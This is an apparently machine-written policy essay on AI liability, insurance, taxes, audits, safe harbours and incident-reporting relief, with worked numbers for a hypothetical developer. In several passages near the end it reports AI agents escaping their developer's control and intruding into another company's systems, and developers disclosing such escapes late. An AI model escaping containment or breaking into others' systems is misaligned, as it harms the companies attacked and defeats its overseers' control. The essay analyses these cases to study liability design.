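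When insurers exclude AI risks from their general policies, developers and deployers bear more of the cost of harm. This can encourage a company with large assets to be careful, but victims of a small company can collect less. Exclusions also move AI risks into separate policies, and an insurer selling such a policy has more reason to examine the AI system.

Specialist insurers have begun to offer such policies. Armilla, which works with insurers at Lloyd's of London, launched one in 2025 that can pay out when an AI system performs much worse than it did in an initial assessment. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which launched publicly the same year, combines insurance for AI agents with a safety standard, an independent audit and repeated technical tests. Armilla has advertised coverage limits of up to $25m, and AIUC has advertised limits of up to $50m.

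These policies suit a business that uses a chatbot or an agent, but an accident with the example developer's model would cause outsiders 360 times as much harm as a $50m policy could cover. Frontier developers can buy more cover, but not enough for an accident that large. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had obtained up to $300m of cover for emerging AI risks, though one of its sources said the true figure was much lower. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were considering setting aside investors' money for legal claims.

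Weil told AXRP that the largest insurance policies of any kind are around $10bn. If the example developer had to buy that much cover at a premium that followed the risk, it would in effect have $15bn at stake, including its own $5bn, and would choose the basic programme. Weil would therefore require insurance for harm up to the largest policy a developer could obtain, and use punitive damages to charge for the risk above it. If a developer showed that it could insure itself for $100bn, punitive damages would charge only for the risk above that amount.

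### Nuclear insurance under the Price-Anderson Act

American nuclear power has a compulsory scheme for accidents too large for ordinary insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which Congress has extended to 2065, now provides cover in layers:

1. The operator of each large nuclear site buys $500m of private insurance.
2. If the damage is greater, the operators of all large reactors contribute up to about $166m per reactor, in yearly instalments. With roughly 95 reactors, this brings the total to about $16bn.
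3. The law caps the industry's liability at that total. Congress has promised to consider further compensation, but victims have no guarantee of receiving it.

Only the first layer has ever paid out. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers spent about $71m on claims and legal costs.

Operators pay for the second layer only after an accident, so no insurer has to keep $16bn in reserve. The arrangement also gives each operator a reason to care about the others' safety. After Three Mile Island, the industry created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and rates plants. Joseph Rees described the result in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), whose title refers to the damage one company's accident could do to the rest.

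A shared layer would improve safety only if AI developers could inspect one another and expel or penalise a careless member, which is difficult for rivals that guard their research. Suppose five developers divided the $18bn of damages equally, at $3.6bn each. Including its own loss, the example developer would have $5.6bn at stake, which is too little to make even the basic programme worthwhile. But the other four would have good reason to insist on the extended programme, because it would reduce their expected payments by about $101m in total and cost the example developer only $41m more than doing nothing.

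A legal cap on liability weakens incentives further. Dari Mattiacci points out that it can make a company judgment-proof in the same way as a lack of assets. If Congress capped liability for an AI accident at $10bn, the example developer would have $12bn at stake and would choose the basic programme, even if it could afford to pay $18bn. It would also have no financial reason to limit damage beyond the cap.

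For nuclear power, this loss of incentive may be small, because a serious accident destroys an expensive plant and a federal regulator sets detailed safety rules. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2008 that the liability cap was worth less than 1% of the cost of electricity from a new plant.

Weil rejects the Price-Anderson Act as a model for AI because nobody yet knows which rules would make a highly capable AI system safe. Regulators therefore can't replace the incentive that a liability cap removes, as they can at a nuclear plant. He thinks a cap makes sense for compensating victims but not for preventing a catastrophe. Congress could still adopt the Act's other layers without the cap, requiring AI developers to buy insurance and share larger losses while leaving each of them liable for the rest.

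## Combining taxes, liability, audits and subsidies

A developer that couldn't pay for its worst possible accident can still pay for smaller ones, so liability can cover part of the harm to outsiders. A government then has to decide which other instruments should cover the rest. If it combines them badly, a developer may pay twice for the same harm or not pay for it at all.

### When liability works better than regulation

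In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell compared liability with safety rules that apply before an accident. He weighed who knows the risk, whether the company can pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run. A risk-based tax resembles regulation because it also takes effect in advance and depends on what officials know.

Liability has the advantage when companies understand their risks better than officials do, since each company can then choose the precautions that suit it. An AI developer, for example, has the test results and training records for its own model. But Shavell also recognised that a public agency may know more than companies when the knowledge takes special effort or expertise to produce. The risk that a model could help someone build a biological weapon seems to be such a case, because governments keep some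 of the relevant evidence secret.

A developer's limited ability to pay damages is a reason to prefer regulation over liability. It matters a great deal for a disaster that would bankrupt the developer, but hardly matters for small harms such as a chatbot granting the wrong refunds.

Regulation is also better if the company would probably escape a lawsuit because the harm is spread thinly, appears years later or is hard to trace. AI can cause all three kinds of harm. Hugging Face's decision not to sue OpenAI shows that even an obvious victim may not go to court.

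Liability is usually cheaper to administer, because courts act only after an accident, whereas a regulator has to examine careful and careless companies alike. This advantage is uncertain for frontier AI, because there are few developers to examine and a large lawsuit can be very expensive. If legal costs were $1 for every $10 that victims received, the expected legal cost of an $18bn claim against the example developer would be $5.4m under the extended programme. If legal costs equalled the compensation, the expected cost would be $54m, and even a thorough examination would probably be cheaper.

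Liability therefore looks better suited to everyday errors, and regulation or taxes to catastrophes. But the same model can cause both, so a government can't simply assign each developer to one system.

### A minimum standard backed by liability

Shavell analysed liability and regulation together in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984). The regulator in this model can't tell more dangerous companies from less dangerous ones, so any single standard will be too lax for some and too strict for others. Liability leads the more dangerous companies to exceed the standard, but only if they can pay damages and expect victims to sue. He found that the best standard is lower when combined with liability than when used alone.

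Suppose a regulator can't distinguish the example developer's model from another whose accident probabilities are all 30% lower. The extended programme is best for the first model and the basic programme for the second. The table shows the total cost to society under four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Example developer's model | Less dangerous model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic programme required, no liability | $150m | $114m | $264m |
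| Extended programme required, no liability | $140m | $122m | $262m |
| Basic programme required, strict liability, both developers can pay in full | $140m | $114m | $254m |
| Basic programme required, strict liability, each developer has only $5bn at stake | $150m | $114m | $264m |

Without liability, the regulator should require the extended programme. With liability, it should require only the basic one, unless there is more than an 80% chance that the developers have too little at stake. If the developers can pay damages, the example developer upgrades voluntarily and the other doesn't spend money on an upgrade it doesn't need.

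The minimum standard matters most if the developers can't pay. If each had $5bn at stake and there were no standard, neither would run a safety programme, and the total cost to society would be $340m.

Shavell also argued that complying with regulation generally shouldn't make a company immune from lawsuits, because the company would then have no reason to do more than the rules required. In the third row of the table, the example developer would stop at the basic programme if compliance protected it from liability.

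### Liability at the centre or in the gaps

Legal scholars disagree about how much liability can contribute to frontier AI safety. In a 2024 article for Lawfare, Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung gave it an important but secondary role. By Weil's account, they see it mainly as a way to fill gaps until governments introduce meaningful regulation. They doubt that liability can deal with very large harms or adapt quickly enough, and they worry that some developers will irrationally press ahead whatever the legal risk.

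Weil wants the reverse, with liability at the centre and other instruments used where it falls short. He prefers liability to a tax for AI because he thinks its risks differ from those of climate change. Scientists can estimate the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide, but nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station, so a tax works better than a lawsuit for carbon emissions. He expects that the danger added by an AI developer's decision will be hard to estimate in advance, but that an accident will be easier to trace to the system that caused it.

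The comparison is convincing for an incident like the Hugging Face intrusion, which investigators traced to OpenAI's agents, but less so for a weapon whose makers took advice from several chatbots, or for fraud that anyone could have committed with any of a dozen models.

One objection to strict liability is that AI also benefits people who don't pay for it, so developers that had to pay for all the harm might release too little. Weil proposes paying for those benefits directly, through grants, tax credits or prizes, while still charging for the harm. In an earlier example, a model would have earned $130m and given customers another $30m of unpaid benefits, but strict liability kept it off the market. With a $30m subsidy, the developer would release it with the extended programme and keep $20m. Subsidies could be limited to models with such benefits, whereas weaker liability would help every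 model.

Weil also thinks regulation would slow innovation at least as much as liability for the same reduction in risk, because officials would make some rules too strict and others too lax. Rules work well for spreading established precautions, but they can't easily make a company look for new ones. Under strict liability, a developer that discovers a better precaution saves money on damages. Weil notes that his opponents accept that strict liability has this advantage over negligence. However, this incentive depends on the developer expecting to pay, which is the weak point of liability for catastrophes.

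Weil would have legislators settle the rules in advance to address slow courts, and would require insurance to address reckless developers. He calls compulsory insurance "a bit of a hybrid" between liability and regulation. It shares part of the information problem that he sees in regulation, because the official who sets the required amount of insurance has to judge, before anyone has been hurt, how much harm a model could do. This is still easier than setting a tax, because the insurer estimates the probability of that harm.

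He also accepts several gaps that liability can't fill:

- A foreign developer may be beyond the reach of a country's courts unless a treaty makes judgments enforceable.
- Private lawsuits lose much of their force if a government takes over AI development.
- A developer may be unable to protect its model from a hostile state's hackers, however much it would owe for a theft, so it may need security rules and government help.
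- Some harm has no plausible defendant. Weil imagines that Meta publishes a model, Chinese developers learn from it and catch up, and OpenAI reacts by rushing out a system that hurts someone. No court would hold Meta responsible.

Governments would fund safety research that rival developers can use for free, and exemptions from competition law might let developers slow down together. The remaining dispute is largely about whether small accidents usually come before the first serious one. If so, courts can make developers pay for the risks those accidents reveal, but otherwise governments have to rely mostly on rules and taxes.

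### Why an ideal tax is hard to collect

Guerreiro and colleagues use one economic model to compare taxes, liability, testing and regulatory approval. A developer first chooses how far its algorithm will depart from existing technology. A larger departure makes the algorithm more useful but its effects on other people more uncertain. The developer can then release it to everyone at once, or try it on a small group and decide in a second period whether to sell it widely. The economists call this trial beta testing, and its purpose is to find harm to society as well as faults in the product.

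With expected harms measured per user, the developer releases the algorithm immediately if:

benefit to the user − harm to the user > harm to the developer

Immediate release is best for society only if:

benefit to the user − harm to the user > harm to everyone else, including the developer

The developer's choice matches what is best for society when an algorithm is very safe, so nobody needs to hold it back, or very uncertain, so even the developer wants to test it. The developer releases algorithms between these extremes without a trial, although a trial would be better for society. It also later keeps selling some algorithms that society would be better off withdrawing.

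Testing can also make bolder innovation worthwhile. In one numerical example, the developer chooses an innovation level of 0.6 and releases the product at once. Society would prefer a more cautious 0.16 if it had to release the product untested, but 10.7 if a test could reveal the harm first, because it could then abandon the product after a bad result.

Either of two taxes would give the developer the right incentives under ideal conditions. One charges for the harm that actually happens, which makes it equivalent to full liability. The other charges for the expected harm in advance. The developer would pay the same on average under both, but the two taxes fail for different reasons.

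The tax on actual harm fails if the developer can't pay it. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that the developer never pays more than its revenue, so it ignores any harm above that amount. The advance tax avoids this problem. If the expected harm to others exceeds the revenue, the product shouldn't be released, and a tax that takes the entire revenue is enough to stop the release. This argument depends on the developer collecting everything the product is worth to its users. A real product may be worth more to users than they pay, so the tax could stop a useful release.

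The advance tax works less well when the developer and the government disagree about the risk. An optimistic developer underestimates the harm it will suffer itself, so the ideal tax corrects for the difference in beliefs. But the government can't observe the developer's beliefs, and the developer can lower its tax by pretending to be pessimistic. Even with the right correction, the developer may choose the wrong level of innovation because the two sides may disagree about what future tests will show.

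The economists conclude that these taxes are unworkable for AI. That conclusion seems too strong for the decision to release, because the correction concerns only the developer's own share of the harm, which is tiny in a model with a million households.

The example developer also shows that disagreement about risk weakens a tax less than it weakens liability. Suppose the developer believes that every accident probability is a tenth of the true value. Under full strict liability, it expects to pay $20m with no safety programme and $86m with the extended one, so it does nothing. Under a correct Pigouvian tax, it expects to pay $182m with no programme and about $135m with the extended one. It would choose the extended programme even if it thought an accident was impossible, because the tax saving alone exceeds the programme's cost. If the government underestimates the danger instead, this weakens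 the tax but not liability, which doesn't depend on the government's estimate.

### Testing, approval and liability together

Instead of a tax, Guerreiro and colleagues recommend mandatory testing combined with regulatory approval, much as governments regulate medicines. Under this policy, a well-informed regulator makes the right testing and release decisions for any algorithm already built. But the developer doesn't pay for the harm that remains after approval, so under the model's main assumptions the developer builds a riskier algorithm than society would want.

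Suppose a developer can build a cautious model with $10m of expected harm to outsiders or an ambitious one with $54m. The ambitious model would earn the developer $20m more, and both are worth releasing once they exist. The developer builds the ambitious model and the regulator approves it, although society would have been $24m better off with the cautious one.

A regulator can't prevent this by threatening to refuse anything except the ideal design, because the threat isn't credible. Once the developer has spent the money, refusing a useful product would only make society worse off. Liability or a tax on the remaining harm would remove the developer's reason to build the riskier model.

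The paper's first version, from 2023, was more favourable to such a combination. It found that mandatory testing with liability came close to the best outcome if tests were cheap, even when the developer could pay only limited damages. The 2024 revision gives more weight to disagreement about risk.

| Policy | What it achieves | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory testing | Reveals some harm before general release | The developer may release a harmful product anyway |
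| Liability | Gives the right incentives if the developer can pay and judges the risk correctly | Harm beyond its ability to pay, and excessive optimism |
| Testing and approval | Gets the release decision right for each product | The developer builds products that are too risky |
| Testing and liability | Comes close to the best outcome if tests are cheap | An optimistic developer may still take too much risk |

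Approval also requires expertise that governments mostly lack. Guerreiro and colleagues cite a 2024 count of large AI models in which companies had built 71 on their own and governments had built two. A regulator would have to judge a model's benefits as well as its dangers, including harm to users if users tend to overlook it. Guerreiro and colleagues think the policy requires large public investment in computing power and staff.

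### Charging twice for the same harm

If a full Pigouvian tax and full damages each give a developer the right incentive, a government that imposes both charges the developer twice for the same harm. The example developer's extended programme leaves $54m of expected harm to outsiders. The table shows what the developer would pay under different combinations if it ran that programme. In the rows with half damages, the developer can pay only half of the outsiders' loss, and the government sets the tax to cover the other half.

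| Charges | Expected charge for harm to outsiders | Developer's total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full tax or full damages | $54m | $140m |
| Full tax and full damages | $108m | $194m |
| Half tax and half damages | $54m | $140m |
| Half tax and a legal shield against damages | $27m | $113m |
| No tax and a legal shield against damages | $0 | $86m |

The true cost to society is $140m. A developer that pays both charges in full still prefers the extended programme to the alternatives, but it would hold back a model worth $170m, even though that exceeds the cost to society. It might also spend too much on safety. A further precaution that cost $15m and prevented $10m of expected harm would save the developer $19m, because it would otherwise pay twice for the $9m of that harm that falls on outsiders.

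The opposite error occurs when a certificate gives the developer both a lower tax and protection from liability. With half the tax and no damages to pay, the developer would release a model worth $120m and expect to keep $7m, while society would lose $20m. Even if the audit is perfectly accurate, the developer is undercharged because the government has rewarded the same evidence twice.

Subsidies can cause a similar problem. If the example developer already paid for all the expected harm, a 25% credit for safety spending would cut the cost of the extended programme by another $20m, bringing the developer's total cost to $120m. The developer would then release a model worth $130m, even though the release would cost society $140m.

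An obvious remedy for double charging is to subtract the tax from any damages, but that hardly helps. Deducting $54m from an $18bn award would be worth only about $160,000 to the developer on average, because the accident is so unlikely. The adjustment has to go the other way, so that the tax covers only what courts are not expected to collect:

tax = probability of harm × (outsiders' loss − damages the developer would pay)

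If the example developer could lose at most $5bn, the tax would equal the expected unpaid harm, which falls from $150m with no safety programme to $45m with the extended one. Together, this tax and the expected damages give the developer the same incentives as a full Pigouvian tax. The government would make the same adjustment for compulsory insurance, because the premium already includes expected damages.

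This design also makes mistakes in the tax less serious. With a tax alone, the example developer switches to the basic programme if the rate is about a fifth too low. If it could lose $12bn in an accident and the tax covered the rest, it would not switch until the rate was about 40% too low. However, the tax authority has to predict both the accident and the outcome of the lawsuits, and developers would have a reason to exaggerate how much they expected to pay in court.

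### California's safe harbour

Some proposals offer developers legal protection as a reward for safety work. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes letting developers opt into certification by private bodies that the government authorises. In return, developers would get protection from liability when customers misuse their models.

California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed a similar exchange. The state's attorney general would have designated private organisations to certify AI systems, and certification would have given developers a defence against lawsuits over personal injury and property damage. The legislation California adopted in 2026 creates a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring, but validating an auditor doesn't by itself protect the auditor's client from a lawsuit.

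The original exchange would have taken away some or all of victims' right to compensation, given developers more certainty about their legal risks, and encouraged them to let outsiders examine their systems. If the law otherwise imposed strict liability, a complete defence for the extended programme would give the example developer a strong reason to seek certification, because it would cut the developer's cost from $140m to $86m, while doing nothing would still cost $200m.

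A complete defence in effect replaces strict liability with a negligence rule under which a private auditor decides what counts as reasonable care. Because the auditor decides before the accident, the developer knows whether it is protected and doesn't have to fear being judged by a jury with hindsight. But the auditor's mistakes also become final. If it certified a model with a hidden fault and the fault caused the $18bn accident, the victims would get nothing from the developer, even if overwhelming evidence emerged afterwards.

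A weaker defence could presume that a certified developer took reasonable care but let victims prove otherwise. Victims could then correct for a bad audit, provided they could obtain the developer's records. Even this weaker defence can reduce precautions. Suppose victims can prove fault half the time under a negligence rule, so the example developer runs the extended programme. If the developer could get a certificate whichever programme it ran, and the certificate lowered victims' chance of proving fault to 35%, it would choose the basic programme.

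If auditors are validated but the developers they certify get no shield from liability, victims can still sue. Developers gain less from certification, so fewer may volunteer, but they can still use a good audit in court as evidence of care. If the audit is wrong, a victim can challenge it with other evidence. A legislature that wanted to offer developers more could shield them from punitive damages only, or offer a shield that a developer loses if it learns of a danger after the audit and does nothing.

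### The Illinois bill on critical harms

An Illinois bill, SB 3444, proposed to shield frontier AI developers from liability for critical harms, defined as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1bn of property damage. The shield would apply if the developer had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published its safety and transparency reports. OpenAI backed the bill in 2026 and argued that it would help avoid a patchwork of state rules. Illinois approved a different frontier AI bill, SB 315.

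Under SB 3444, victims would have given up compensation for accidents caused by ordinary carelessness, and the public would have gained published safety reports. These could help researchers and customers, but a developer's report is much weaker evidence than an independent audit. The liability protection could have failed the public without any mistake by an auditor, because a developer could have qualified with its own inaccurate report, as long as its conduct wasn't reckless.

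Suppose the reports cost the example developer $1m. If courts didn't consider it reckless to release the model without a safety programme, doing so would cost the developer $21m and it would have no reason to run one. If courts considered that reckless but accepted the basic programme, full liability would raise the cost of having no programme to about $200m, and the developer would run the basic one. The shield would thus in effect lower the safety standard for the worst accidents from reasonable care, which negligence law requires, to avoiding recklessness.

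The threshold also gives a careless developer less financial reason to contain an accident that is about to cross it. The developer could owe $900m for an accident that did $900m of property damage, but nothing for one that did $1.1bn. Weil's proposal for punitive damages after near misses shows how a legislature could shield developers from claims they couldn't pay while still charging them for the risk of catastrophe. Without such a charge, or a tax in its place, a shield leaves the public to bear the expected harm.

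The practical loss would be smaller for a developer that could pay only a fraction of the damages anyway. But a company with $3bn available to pay victims would keep that money, and its insurers would have less reason to examine its models.

### Protection for companies that report incidents

CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, met on 12 November 2026 and discussed how providers of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, could disclose attacks and weaknesses without fear of legal consequences. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a CSIS newsletter, says the task force urged federal agencies to give companies that voluntarily report in good faith at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility, and called for clearer reporting requirements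 with less duplication.

The reports differ on who would benefit. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes advice not to take enforcement action against attacked companies whose defences AI has overwhelmed. But Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Arabic article relaying a Bloomberg report, says the aim was to get AI companies to report serious incidents.

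The distinction matters because the two groups control different precautions. Hugging Face could have improved its defences, while OpenAI could have contained its agents. Relief for a target makes sense if its defences were reasonable until AI made attacks much stronger, as the task force argues. Relief for the company whose agents escaped would reduce its incentive to prevent such an attack.

Government agencies would give up some fines and orders, and in return they would learn about attacks sooner. One report can help many companies fix the same weakness, but such information is scarce. According to CNA, OpenAI and other developers often disclosed their agents' escapes weeks or months after they happened, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. The advice concerns enforcement by agencies, which can decline to impose a penalty but can't cancel a victim's private lawsuit.

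No audit is involved, so the comparable mistake would be accepting an incomplete report or believing a company that blamed sophisticated AI for a failure of basic security. Agencies could reduce this risk by checking some reports and making the protection depend on the reports' accuracy.

A company will report an incident that nobody else knows about only if:

penalty after reporting < chance of discovery × penalty after concealment

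Suppose a company faces a $20m penalty for poor security whether it reports an incident or conceals it and is discovered, and the chance of discovery is 30%. Concealment costs $6m on average, so the company doesn't report. An agency could persuade it to report by cutting the penalty for reported incidents to less than $6m, but the company would then have less reason to prevent incidents. Alternatively, the agency could keep the $20m penalty for reported incidents and raise the total penalty for concealed ones to more than $67m. The company would then report and still pay $20m for its poor security.

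Under a system that NASA has run for American aviation since 1976, pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. The protection doesn't cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations. A similar rule for AI could protect a developer that promptly reported a harmless escape by its agents, but not one whose agents had broken into another company's systems.

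The task force's advice makes reporting easier but, as these accounts describe it, adds no penalty for failing to report. Its October warning to developers hadn't specified a penalty either.
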